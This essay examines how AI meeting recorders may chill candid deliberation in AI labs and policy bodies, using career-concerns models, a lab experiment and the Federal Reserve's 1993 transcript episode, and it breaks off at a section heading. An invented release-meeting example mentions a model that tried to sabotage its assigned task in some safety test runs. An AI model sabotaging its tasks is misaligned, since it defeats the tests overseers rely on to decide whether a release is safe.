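# AI Recording of Meetings and Candid Deliberation in Safety and Governance Organisations

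## What AI meeting recording does and whom it exposes a speaker to

AI transcription software records a meeting, turns the speech into text attributed to each speaker and usually writes a summary. It may be a feature of a video-call service such as Microsoft Teams or Zoom, a bot from a company such as Otter.ai or Fireflies that joins the call as an extra participant, or part of a wallet-sized recorder on the table. Before these tools spread, most working meetings left either no record or a page of minutes, an edited summary that often omits names. AI transcription produces a verbatim transcript, a near word-for-word record of who said what, even for meetings too routine to have had a note-taker.

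AI meeting recorders save time, help people who are deaf or working in a second language, and settle later arguments about who agreed to what. The main worry, apart from privacy, is a chilling effect, where people say less, or say safer things, because they fear how their words may be used. This matters a good deal in AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and in the government institutes, regulators and advisory groups that make AI policy. Much of their safety work consists of people in meetings judging incomplete evidence.

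### How common it is

About a third of American workers (33.4%) have had an AI notetaker in a work meeting, according to a July 2026 online survey of 500 employed adults reported in KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*. Another 22.4% could not say whether a tool had recorded them. The estimate is rough, since a law firm commissioned the survey and the margin of error is 4.4 points either way. It also combines people who have had a notetaker in one meeting with people who have one daily. Of the 167 respondents who reported having a notetaker in a meeting, 34.7% said someone always asked permission first, and 25.1% said nobody ever asked.

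Far fewer people seem to run such a tool themselves. Among American employees who used AI at work in 2025, 12% told Gallup they used meeting assistants or transcription tools, according to Voronoi, a site that charts survey data. Some of the gap between 12% and 33% must come from a year's growth and from different questions. Zoom (2026) reported in May that paid users of AI Companion, its assistant, had grown 184% in a year. But part of the gap exists because one person's notetaker records everybody on the call.

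None of these surveys gives separate figures for AI labs or policy bodies. The nearest proxy is the technology sector, where 44% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 16% of all American employees, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those figures cover AI of every kind, so they suggest that labs use transcription more than most employers do, but not how much more. Boards are warier of AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a spring survey of company secretaries and in-house lawyers, found that 47% of public companies did not expressly support AI in board work and that 71% of respondents did not know whether their directors had used it for meeting-related tasks.

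### A doubt at a release meeting

In an invented case, eleven people at a lab join a call to decide whether to release a new model. According to a slide, the model tried to sabotage its assigned task in 0.4% of safety test runs, well under the lab's limit. The night before, a junior evaluator noticed that some runs had crashed partway through. The scoring script may have counted those runs as clean, but she has not had time to check. She says, "I'm not sure I believe that number. I think some crashed runs got counted as passes. I might be wrong." An engineer replies that an earlier step should have filtered out the crashes. She says that would settle most of her worry, and the head of testing asks for a recount anyway.

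That minute of talk contains most of the elements of candid deliberation. The evaluator voiced dissent by disagreeing with the slide in front of her superiors, whether or not she would later have voted against release. She also raised a risk by telling colleagues that something might be unsafe before she could prove it. She presented her idea as half-formed, so that someone who knew the filtering step could test it on the spot. When she heard a good answer, she shifted her view towards it in front of everyone, and nobody treated the change as a defeat.

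Safety decisions depend on this kind of talk because the relevant knowledge is scattered, and the person who has read the logs is often not the person who decides. Waiting for proof can also mean waiting until after the release. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the scoring error is real. A recount would take an afternoon, which is easily worth it for the lab if there is that much chance it has misread a safety test. But the evaluator has a nine-in-ten chance of being wrong in front of people who influence her career. If the meeting isn't recorded, most of them will have forgotten by the following week. A transcript with her name on it makes her doubt easy to find later whether or not it was correct, though if it was correct, she also has proof that she spoke up. How she weighs that possible proof against a lasting record of a likely mistake depends on who she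 thinks will read the transcript and how they will judge her.

### From microphone to reader

In Microsoft Teams, new meeting policies allow transcription by default, but a user still has to start or schedule it. According to Microsoft, if an employer sets a compliance recording policy, recording starts automatically every time an employee joins a meeting.

Speech recognition then converts the sound into text, and the software identifies each speaker. Many tools do this with a voiceprint, a profile of the acoustic features that distinguish one person's voice, as the lawyer Chris Pluymers describes in Jamaica Gleaner's *AI note-takers promise easy meeting recaps, but becomes data someone else holds* (2026). Teams attaches a name and a time to what each person says, so the evaluator's doubt now appears in the transcript under her name.

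Transcription can introduce mistakes. Lawyers worry that a tool will transcribe "does matter" as "doesn't matter", an example from The Star's *All those AI notetakers?*. If the software dropped the "not" from "I'm not sure I believe that number", the evaluator would appear to be vouching for the result. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* adds that errors may be more frequent for speakers whose accents the tool handles badly, and that a transcript loses tone of voice, which can make a joke look like a serious accusation.

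Next, a language model summarises the transcript. For the release meeting, it might write that the evaluator "raised concerns about the validity of the sabotage results". That would be accurate but would leave out both "I might be wrong" and her reply to the engineer. People who missed the call may read only this sentence. Tech.co's *Study* describes a 2025 survey in which 29% of employees had skipped a meeting because they assumed AI notes would cover what they missed, and 48% named inaccuracy or loss of nuance as a drawback of such notes.

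Teams stores the transcript next to the recording in the company's online file storage, where users can search it. Companies have recorded video calls for years, but people rarely rewatch them. Practical 365's *Best Practices for Teams Meeting Recordings Governance* cites Microsoft research in which 99% of recorded meetings were not watched again after 120 days. To find the evaluator's remark in a video, someone had to suspect that it was there and sit through the call. Anyone with access to the transcript can find it in a second by searching for "crashed runs", perhaps while looking for something else.

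Mayer Brown describes companies feeding transcripts and summaries into customer databases and internal knowledge bases, where people who were not at the meeting can come across them. An organiser can limit who opens a Teams transcript, but Microsoft notes that this setting does not restrict third-party apps. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a separate control for these, under which administrators would have to give explicit permission before apps and AI agents could continue fetching transcripts through its programming interface.

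So the evaluator's words may reach people beyond the eleven on the call. Colleagues who missed the meeting may read them to catch up. Her manager may read them when writing her performance review, one of the secondary uses that Mayer Brown lists, and an internal investigator may read them if the release goes badly. The tool's vendor may also hold a copy. Some vendors resell data or train their own models on customers' transcripts, according to the Jamaica Gleaner article, and information about a meeting can stay with the vendor after the customer has deleted the content.

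The most likely readers outside the organisation are opponents in a lawsuit. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records, a request for every document on a topic covers transcripts even if it doesn't mention them. Regulators can also demand records, and Christoffer Lee, a lawyer quoted in The Star, expects both regulators and litigants to start asking specifically for AI transcripts. Journalists have to rely on a leak, a court filing or, for meetings at a public agency, a freedom of information request.

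The newest readers of meeting records are other AI systems. From January 2027, Teams is due to start producing what Microsoft (2026) calls meeting memory, a file of AI-written insights about each meeting that its assistants consult when answering questions. The feature will be on by default wherever automatic recaps are on. Only people with access to the meeting can get answers that draw on its file, but one of them could ask a year later who had doubts about a release and get an evaluator's name without opening the transcript. Microsoft also stores users' questions to its assistant, and the replies, as compliance copies, according to its *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*.

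### Recording, keeping and reading

People arguing about AI transcription often conflate three choices: whether to record, how long to keep the record, and who may read it and when. An organisation can be strict about one and lax about another. The US Federal Reserve, for instance, transcribes its interest-rate meetings in full, keeps the transcripts permanently, and publishes them about five years later. Speakers are protected only by this publication lag, the time between a meeting and the release of its record. A lab that circulated the same kind of transcript on the afternoon of the meeting would record just as much but let people read it within hours. The evaluator might speak freely under the Federal Reserve's arrangement but not under the lab's.

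Commercial software now combines these choices in odd ways. Live captions in Teams turn speech into text and attach names, but Teams does not save the captions. A feature that Microsoft (2026) scheduled for October writes an AI summary of a meeting but saves no transcript or recording. By default, the summary stays in the organiser's files for 120 days. Practical 365 reports that Teams recordings also expire after 120 days by default, although an administrator can set any period from one day to "never", and that the owner can recover an expired file from a recycle bin.

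Meeting memory lasts five years by default and can outlast the transcript. A product roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) presents this as a purpose of the feature, since the assistant can keep answering questions after the transcript has expired or when nobody saved one. Even if the evaluator were told that "we delete transcripts after a month", she would still need to ask about the summary, the memory file and any copy that an outside app had taken.

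The memory files contain no verbatim extracts, so an adversary could not quote the evaluator's exact words from one. Teams also does not create them for encrypted meetings or for meetings whose organiser has restricted copying. But users cannot open or change the files, so if the software had misunderstood her doubt, she could not see or correct the error.

### What speakers might do

People who know all this could respond in at least four ways. The evaluator might say less. For example, she could wait to speak until she had checked the logs, and the release might go ahead in the meantime. Mayer Brown gives a similar warning about workplace investigations, where recording an interview "may chill candor and discourage participation". The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction by lawyers rather than a measured effect.

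She might instead prepare better. Knowing that her words would be kept, she could stay late, do the recount and bring a number rather than a hunch. Economists who study committees call this the discipline effect. It would help a safety decision, as long as people still raised the doubts that nobody had time to check.

Or she might ring the head of testing an hour beforehand and settle the matter in a pre-meeting, an unrecorded conversation in which people decide their positions before the formal one. Some lawyers already avoid speaking in front of AI notetakers. Jeffrey Gifford, a corporate lawyer in Texas, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that he removes them before a meeting begins. Justin Daniels, an attorney in Atlanta, says in the Jamaica Gleaner article that he will not discuss anything of substance until the tool is off. If she raises her doubt by phone,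 fewer people hear it, and the engineer who knew about the filtering step might not be on the call.

Or she might carry on as before. People get used to microphones, and she may think, with some justification, that nobody goes back to old meetings. If senior staff at her lab often admit to being wrong, she may have little reason to fear a record of her own mistakes.

These responses are hard to distinguish using the transcript alone. If the transcript of the release meeting is short and orderly and contains no objections, the evaluator might have kept her doubt to herself, resolved it through careful work the night before, or raised it by phone that morning. To find out which, a researcher needs to compare the meeting with similar unrecorded ones, or find evidence of what the participants said and knew outside it.

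## How concern for reputation changes what committee members say

Economic models of career concerns predict when someone in the evaluator's position will prepare harder, keep quiet or stick to her position. Career concerns are the wish to be judged able by people who affect one's future jobs or standing. Outsiders cannot see ability directly, so they infer it from what a person does and says, which gives her a reason to act the way they think an able person acts. A transcript gives them more evidence. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) point out that transparency generally amplifies the existing effects of career concerns, which can mean better work or worse advice.

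### Working harder to look able

The standard model comes from Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A manager's output each year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Neither she nor her potential employers know her ability. The employers see her output, and her wage the next year depends on how able they think she is. Since they cannot tell effort from ability, she has a reason to work hard.

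Employers are not fooled, because they know that anyone in her position would do the same, and they subtract the effort they expect when judging her ability. But if she worked less, they would still subtract that amount and mistake her lower output for lower ability. Holmstrom compares her position to a rat race.

In this model, employees work harder when employers observe output more accurately, and newcomers usually work hardest. Both results depend on the weight employers give to new evidence, which is *e*/(*k* + *e*), where *k* is the precision of what they already know about an employee's ability and *e* is the precision of the new evidence. Suppose employers know as much about a newcomer as they would learn from one year's output. The next year's output then makes up half of their next judgement of her. For a colleague with nine further years of output, it makes up one eleventh. If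 a change in the rules doubles the precision of new evidence, those weights rise to two thirds and one sixth, so the newcomer's stake in the coming year rises by 17 percentage points and her colleague's by 8. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmstrom's mathematics but left the results qualitatively the same.

This reasoning underlies the discipline effect. On a committee, Hansen and colleagues take effort to mean gathering and studying information before the meeting, like the evaluator's late-night recount. The effect may fade, though. As observers learn how able she is, each new piece of evidence changes their opinion less, and a searchable archive of everything she has said would speed up that learning. Holmstrom found that effort persists only if ability keeps changing, so that observers always have more to learn.

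Effort in this model always produces something useful. In a meeting, a person can also improve her reputation by changing what she reports.

### Agreeing to look able

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who decide one after another whether to invest. Each manager is either smart, with some insight into whether the investment will pay off, or dumb, with a view that is pure noise, and none knows which he is. Under certain conditions, the second manager ignores his own information and copies the first. Scharfstein and Stein thought this required smart managers to make similar mistakes, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that copying arises without that assumption.

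Suppose everyone at a release meeting starts out 55% confident that a test result is sound, and each person's own reading of the logs is right 60% of the time. The head of testing speaks first and says the result is sound, which raises everyone's confidence to 65%. The evaluator's own reading is that it is unsound, which brings her back to 55%, so "sound" is still the better bet. If she cares only about turning out to be right, she says "sound" too, and nobody learns that the two readings conflicted. If she had spoken first, her confidence would have fallen to 45%, she would have said "unsound", and the group would have heard her evidence.

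*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) applies career concerns to committees, comparing members' incentive to dissent in public and private deliberation. Its evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that members became more reluctant to dissent once they knew the Fed would publish transcripts.

Committee members still face pressure to agree when they all speak at once. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models members who give their views simultaneously, so nobody can copy. Able members all see the facts correctly and therefore agree, so if two members disagree, at least one of them is not able. Suppose half of all experts are able and the rest are guessing. An outsider who hears that two experts agreed should raise his estimate of the chance that each is able from 50% to 60%. If he hears that they disagreed, he should lower it to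 33%. Even a member who lost the argument therefore gains by presenting a united front. Schultz, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Visser and Swank quote, said, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." If a verbatim transcript is published, members who want to look united have to close ranks in the meeting itself.

Transcripts also encourage conformity because they record what people said, usually long before anyone knows whether they were right. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives an example in which the difference between knowing what an adviser said and knowing whether he was right matters. Half of all advisers are able, and the world is equally likely to be in either of two states, which one could call danger and no danger. An able adviser always recognises danger but guesses when there is none. A weak adviser always guesses, and no adviser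 knows which kind he is. If his boss learns only whether he was right, the adviser does best to report what he sees, and he is right five times in eight.

If the boss also learns what he said, "danger" is the more impressive answer, because able advisers see danger more often than weak ones do. An adviser who sees no danger is therefore tempted to report danger anyway. Once the boss expects this, she learns nothing from the report. The adviser ends up giving the same answer whatever he sees, and is right half the time. People who conform move towards whatever their audience expects able people to say, and in an organisation that prizes vigilance, that could be alarm rather than reassurance.

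### Standing out to look able

These models assume that people do not know how able they are. If they do know, the pressure can reverse, as it does in models by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole (1996) and by Gilat Levy (2004 and 2007) that Hansen and colleagues review. An able person with precise evidence will sometimes go against the received view, while a less able person with vague evidence usually should not. Going against it therefore makes a person look able, and less able people do it too often. In Levy's 2007 model, transparency makes committee members take contrarian positions more often.

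How far experts conform or exaggerate depends on how well they know their own ability. Hansen and colleagues cite work by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in which experts with no self-knowledge conform to the prevailing view and those with a great deal may exaggerate to appear confident. Prat also found that giving advisers some information about their own ability reduced the pressure to conform but did not remove it. Newcomers are less likely to know how good they are, so a recording should push a junior evaluator towards agreement. It might push a senior researcher with a settled view of her own ability towards overstatement.

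Members may also want different outcomes. At a release meeting, some may want to ship the product regardless of the test results. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, show that such members have a reason to suppress their leanings when outsiders are watching, so that they look competent and unbiased. They estimate that at the Federal Reserve, the benefit of this restraint outweighed the distortions from members conforming and trying to stand out. Mattozzi and Nakaguma, in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, also conclude that public votes lead to better decisions when biases are large, and secret votes when they are small, and their experiment fits that pattern. Recording may therefore help most where members have a strong interest in one answer. Where they all want the right answer and hold different evidence, recording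 has less bias to restrain and could suppress more information.

### A committee of two

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled a committee of two members who choose between keeping the status quo and changing it. A change needs both votes, and the two options are equally likely to be right. Neither member is biased towards either option, and each knows his own ability. An able member always sees the right answer, while a weak member sees it with a probability between a half and one. The members first hold a show of hands, then tell each other how able they are, then vote. Afterwards everyone learns the right answer. Each member cares only about how likely an observer thinks it is that he is able.

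Fehrler and Hughes compare three regimes. Under secrecy the observer learns only the group's decision. Under "mild transparency" she also sees how each member voted, as with a committee that publishes its votes but not its discussion. Under full transparency she sees everything, including the discussion.

Suppose that half of all members are able and that a weak member's view is right 60% of the time. Under secrecy the observer has to give both members the same credit, so both want the group to be right and neither has a reason to bluff. If at least one member is able, he says so, the other follows him, and the group chooses correctly. Both members are weak in a quarter of groups. Two weak members are both wrong in 16% of cases and split in 48%, and when they split they pick the wrong option half the time. They therefore err 40% of the time, which makes the error rate across all groups 10%,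 whichever option is right.

Under full transparency, no member will admit to being weak while the observer is listening. All members claim to be able, so their claims reveal nothing about ability. They still say honestly which option they think is right, but each then votes for the option he named first. When the status quo is right, the group errs only if both members are weak and mistaken, which happens 4% of the time. When change is right, one mistaken vote is enough to block it. Each member is right 80% of the time, so both are right 64% of the time and the group wrongly keeps the status quo in the other 36% of cases. The average error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

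A weak member may stick to his vote even after he stops believing in it. Suppose he voted for the status quo and his colleague voted for change. He knows that his own view is right 60% of the time and that a colleague's is right 80% of the time on average, so he now thinks there is a 73% chance that change is right. But an able member sees the right answer from the start and never needs to switch, so if he switches, the observer will know he is weak. If he sticks to his vote, he still has a 27% chance of turning out right, in which case the observer will think it 62.5% likely that he is able. Sticking to his vote is therefore better for his reputation.

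In the hypothetical release meeting, the evaluator shifted towards the engineer's answer in front of everyone, which improved the discussion. In this model, shifting like that on the record proves that a member is weak.

How much this harms safety depends on the default. If a lab releases on schedule unless both reviewers vote for delay, then under full transparency the reviewers fail to stop 36% of the releases they should stop, compared with 10% under secrecy. If the lab holds a model back unless both vote to release it, then under full transparency they let through only 4% of the models they should hold, but also hold back 36% of the models that are ready. With these numbers, full transparency is better only if wrongly departing from the default is more than about four times as bad as wrongly keeping to it. Someone who fears a dangerous release far more than a needless delay could reasonably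 accept full transparency, provided that release requires a unanimous vote.

The result also depends on members knowing their own ability. Fehrler and Hughes note that if members did not know it, as in Visser and Swank's model, full transparency would do at least as well as secrecy. A member's reputation would be settled once he had stated his view, so he could vote for whatever seemed right by then.

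### What happened in the laboratory

These ideas are hard to test on real committees because researchers cannot observe members' ability or what they privately knew. Fehrler and Hughes point out that two teams had already used the same Federal Reserve data to support different models. They therefore ran an experiment at ETH Zurich in May 2013 with 132 students, who played 20 rounds in groups of three that changed every round.

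Each group had two student voters and a student observer. The computer picked a blue jar or a red jar by a fair coin toss, and the voters had to say which. A quarter of voters were "well-informed" and received a ball that always matched the jar's colour. The others received a ball from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls matched, so their information was right only 55% of the time. Voters stated a colour, chatted on screen for 90 seconds and then voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it. The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well-informed (under secrecy, she gave one estimate for the group). Voters' pay rose with this estimate, and the observer's pay rose with its accuracy.

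The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar. Blue was the status quo.

| What the observer saw | Blue was right | Red was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and individual votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

As predicted, full transparency led to far more errors than secrecy when change was right and fewer when it was wrong. Both differences are statistically significant. The rise of about six points in the overall error rate is less certain, because the standard errors on the two overall rates are 3.1 and 3.5 points.

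In theory, members whose discussion is private should share everything they know, so publishing their votes should have done no harm and groups should have erred about 25% of the time with either jar. Surprisingly, the error rates in the middle row were statistically indistinguishable from those under full transparency. This was largely because 19% of well-informed voters lied about the colour of their ball and another 5% stayed silent, whereas none did either under secrecy. The observers judged each voter by his own vote, not by whether the group was right, so a well-informed voter did not hurt his reputation by misleading his partner. He could even improve it, because a correct vote is better evidence of ability when fewer weak voters cast one. An AI summary that leaves out the discussion but lists who supported what could create the same incentive.

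Under full transparency, people were more honest than the model predicts. About half of the voters made a claim about how well-informed they were. If those claims had carried no information, three quarters of the people who said they were well-informed would have been lying, but only 51% were. The model also predicts that weak voters never abandon the colour they first named, yet 31% did. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that some people disliked lying or wanted the group to get the right answer. Weak voters also lost little money by switching. When the partner claimed to be well-informed and named the other colour, switching cost a weak voter only 0.65 Swiss francs on average, partly because observers were more forgiving than they should have been.

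Voters became less honest with practice, with 12.9% admitting to being weak in the first ten rounds and 6.8% in the last ten. Voters were still much more open under secrecy, where 92% told their partner how well-informed they were and fewer than 1% of those claims were false.

Students guessing the colour of a jar for about 50 francs are in a very different situation from people in a release meeting. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives even when the stakes are small, but the effect could be much larger or smaller where careers and friendships are involved. Observers in the experiment also learned the right answer within minutes, while after a real safety decision they may wait years or never learn it.

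A committee that is prevented from impressing outsiders in one way may try another. *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets* (Renes and Visser, 2019) reports an experiment in which committees that could not make statements to their evaluators distorted the decision itself more often.

### Bosses, lawyers and conscience

In most of these models, the only audience is outside the room. But the evaluator's most important audience is probably her boss, who may be at the meeting and have his own view. Prat describes a model by Canice Prendergast (1993) in which a subordinate can guess what her boss already believes and bends her report towards it. The boss can get complete honesty by making her pay independent of the report, but then she makes the minimum effort to find anything out.

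*Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2019) models a committee in which colleagues judge a member by how she deliberates, while the outside market sees only the group's decision. Swank and Visser find that concern for reputation among colleagues may hinder deliberation, though concern for reputation also leads members to gather more information. This fits one of the best-known cases of self-censorship, that of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised President Kennedy and had doubts about the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. As Visser and Swank recount, he hesitated to raise them at White House meetings because he feared that others would think it presumptuous for a college professor to challenge the heads of major government institutions. He was worried about the people in the room, who would have heard him with or without a transcript. AI transcription adds absent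 managers and colleagues to that audience.

In the reputation models, being proved right never harms the speaker, but in a lawsuit a correct warning can be the most damaging line in the transcript because it shows that the company knew of the danger. The evaluator might therefore hold back a warning because she thinks it is probably right, and a reputation for good judgement would not help her if her employer blamed her for creating the evidence. Prat mentions the damage third parties can do with disclosed information but sets it aside to study incentives between adviser and boss.

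The models also assume that each member has a finished view before the meeting starts. They leave out thinking aloud, in which someone offers half an idea and a colleague supplies the rest.

In Fehrler and Hughes's model, members do not care whether the group gets the decision right. Safety staff often do, and many took the job for that reason. In Visser and Swank's model, members value both a good decision and a good reputation. If a project needs unanimous support and members cannot misreport their evidence, it takes only one member who cares little enough about reputation to block a bad project. If members can misreport their evidence, that person may vote for the bad project in good faith, because colleagues who care more about their reputations have made it sound better than it is.

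## What happened at the Federal Reserve when members learned they were being transcribed

Testing these models on a real committee requires evidence of what its members said when they believed no record would survive. Such evidence hardly ever exists, but the US Federal Reserve has it by accident. In October 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept 17 years of transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them. Economists treat the episode as a natural experiment, a change that the people involved did not choose, which lets researchers compare behaviour before and after.

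### The discovery of October 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members when every seat is full. Seven are governors, who work in Washington, and twelve are presidents of regional reserve banks. All of them speak at the committee's eight meetings a year, though only twelve can vote at a time. Alan Greenspan chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006.

Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Hansen and colleagues recount that staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript, and they kept a copy. It is still unclear who knew about the transcripts. In *A Corollary of Accountability*, a history written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Todd (2016) concludes that some governors had probably known for years, while some regional presidents learned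 of them only as Greenspan prepared to discuss them with Congress.

Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who chaired the House Banking Committee, pressed the Fed to videotape its meetings and release the tapes in as little as 60 days. At the end of 1992 he wrote to FOMC members to ask whether they knew of any taping and transcribing. Thomas Melzer, president of the St. Louis reserve bank, replied that he would be "strongly opposed to any literal record", which, according to *Look who's talking too*, clearly implied that no such record existed.

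FOMC members held conference calls on 5 and 15 October 1993 to coordinate their testimony to Congress, according to American Banker's *Gonzalez says he has notes on FOMC discussions*. Most learned about the transcripts during the second call. Four days later, 16 Fed officials testified before Gonzalez's committee, which had asked them about notes or records of the meetings. None mentioned the transcripts, the Texas Observer (1994) reported. Greenspan told the hearing that staff taped the meetings and then taped over the recordings, which was true but left out the transcripts.

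Once the story was out, the Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years. It did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995, but from November 1993 members could assume that outsiders would eventually read every word they spoke. Several members thought three years would be enough, but according to Todd, the committee settled on five mainly because Greenspan and others thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would support if someone requested the transcripts under the Freedom of Information Act. Because the Fed releases a whole calendar year at once, the wait can reach six years.

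Members had been recorded for years before 1993, but they believed the recordings would soon be erased. In 1993 they changed their minds about how long the record would last and who would read it, so the episode does not test the effect of recording itself. The discovery also left some members feeling betrayed. Several complained at the time that the Fed was treating their predecessors unfairly by publishing remarks those people had thought were private.

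### What Greenspan predicted

Greenspan had made his case against a verbatim record before most of his colleagues knew that one existed. In his December 1992 letter to Gonzalez, preserved in a staff memo, Bernard and Greenspan's *Chairman Greenspan's response to Mr. Gonzalez* (1992), he argued that members must be free to try out hypotheses and change their views when they hear a better argument. Members felt that a tape or word-for-word transcript would restrict them more than other records, because each remark would appear exactly as they had said it in the give and take of discussion. They also worried that companies and foreign central banks would stop sharing confidential information with them.

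Until the mid-1970s, the committee produced a narrative of each meeting, sometimes 100 pages long, which attributed views to named members and became public after five years. The people who wrote it used the third person and could tidy what they had heard, whereas an AI transcription tool produces a record much closer to the one members feared most.

Greenspan told Congress in 1993, in testimony quoted by Hansen and colleagues, that the committee could not work well if members had to worry about their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" being published. He feared that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also expected members to start settling their positions in private conversations before meetings (see the next section).

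Greenspan had an interest in keeping Congress out of his meetings, so his warning is weak evidence on its own. But it was specific enough for researchers to check. If he was right, members should have disagreed with him less after 1993, asked each other fewer questions and relied more on prepared remarks.

### Fewer people disagreed aloud

Votes are a poor guide to disagreement at the Fed, because members often object in the discussion and then vote with the chair. Tsang and Yang (2024) report in *Agree to Disagree* that only 6.93% of votes between 1976 and 2018 were against the decision. They cite Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston reserve bank, who argued in May 1998 that the committee should consider tightening policy, then voted to leave interest rates unchanged.

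The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997 to capture objections of this kind. She recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. Meade and Stasavage's finding that publication made members more reluctant to dissent is based on these data. Their 2004 working paper reports the effect for opinions on both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about the likely direction of its next move.

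*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts the dissents of voting members in the four years before and the four years after 1993. It leaves out 1993 because it is hard to say what members believed that year. Each four-year period contains 32 meetings.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
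| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |
| – by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |
| Meetings with three or more voiced dissents | 9 | 4 |

Voting members disagreed with Greenspan aloud in about 15% of cases before the discovery and about 8% afterwards. Governors account for 12 of the 21 missing dissents, although they were the members most likely to have known about the transcripts already. The discovery could still have changed their behaviour, since a governor who knew that staff kept a transcript in a filing cabinet had no reason to expect the public to read it.

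Fewer members spoke against Greenspan in the later period, but those who did were about as likely as before to vote with him anyway. In the earlier period, 27 of the 48 voiced dissents came from members who then voted for his proposal, compared with 16 of 27 later.

The political scientists Gardner and Woolley think this evidence does not settle the matter. They point out that open disagreement with Greenspan was already rare and that the decline was small. It was indeed small in absolute terms, from 1.5 voiced dissents per meeting to a little under one. But if most members usually agree, the occasional objection may carry most of the useful information, so losing two every three meetings could matter more than it first appears.

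### Longer speeches, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues analysed the text of the transcripts because counting dissents doesn't show how members talked to each other. They focused on the four years before and after the change and on the 19 members who were serving when it happened.

The study examined two parts of the meeting separately. In the economic round, members take turns describing the state of the economy, using material they have spent weeks gathering. Greenspan, the chair, said little in this round. In the policy round, he said what he wanted to do and the others responded. The effects of preparation should be clearest in the economic round, and any pressure to agree with the chair should appear in the policy round.

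Hansen and colleagues measured what members talked about with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by how often they occur together, without a list of subjects from the researcher. It produced 40 groups, including one mostly of words about inflation and another mostly of words about trade, and estimated how much of each member's contribution drew on each group. Hansen and colleagues compared these estimates with Meade's hand-coded dissents to identify the topics that members tended to discuss when they disagreed with Greenspan. They could then calculate the probability that a given member would agree with him at a given meeting.

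Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because the economy and much else changed in those eight years. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. If concern for reputation caused the change, people with less experience in the Federal Reserve system should have reacted more strongly, as career-concerns models predict. Anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession, cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

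The table gives their results for the policy round. The right-hand column shows the change in a newcomer's behaviour minus the change for a colleague with 20 more years in the system, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

| Policy round | Average change | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No significant difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
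| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers used | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | No significant change | +3.5% |

Before members learned of the transcripts, they made an average of about six statements each in the policy round, with a mean length of roughly 49 words. Afterwards they made about five, with a mean length of roughly 75 words. Members were answering each other less and delivering remarks more. Newcomers pulled back the most, making fewer contributions and covering a narrower range of topics than veterans, though they did not say significantly less in total.

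In the economic round, newcomers became more useful, at least by the available measures. All members used 53% more numbers on average, and the increase was much larger among newcomers, who also raised a wider range of policy topics than before. This is consistent with the discipline effect. The policy round looks more like a conformity effect, in which members who know that others are watching move towards the view of the chair or the group.

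The evidence that members chose their words differently is fairly strong. Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg (2015), in *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?*, compared the transcripts with the meeting summaries that Fed staff had always written for the public. After the change, the language of the meetings moved much closer to that of the summaries. Members used words such as "growth", "market" and "inflation" more and "think" much less.

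The decline of "think" matters because people use it to mark an idea as provisional. A member who says "I think we may be misreading this" invites correction, unlike one who reads out a forecast. The topic model could not have detected the decline because Hansen and colleagues removed "think" before running it, reasoning that the word appeared in too many statements to carry much information about their subject. A word count cannot distinguish a tentative "I think" from a confident one, so the drop suggests but does not prove that half-formed ideas disappeared.

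The evidence on conformity is weaker. Averaged over all members, the predicted probability of dissent did not change significantly after 1993. Newcomers became more likely to agree with Greenspan relative to veterans, but only by about three percentage points. When Hansen and colleagues replaced their own measure with Meade's hand-coded dissents, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

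Predicted dissent stayed level even though the number of actual dissents fell from 48 to 27. The method may be too blunt to pick up the fall, because it infers disagreement from the topics a member discusses, and a person can discuss inflation at length either to support the chair or to oppose him. Some of the fall may also have come from turnover. Swank and colleagues counted everyone who voted, including people who joined after 1993, while Hansen and colleagues followed the same 19 people throughout.

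### Did newcomers gain influence?

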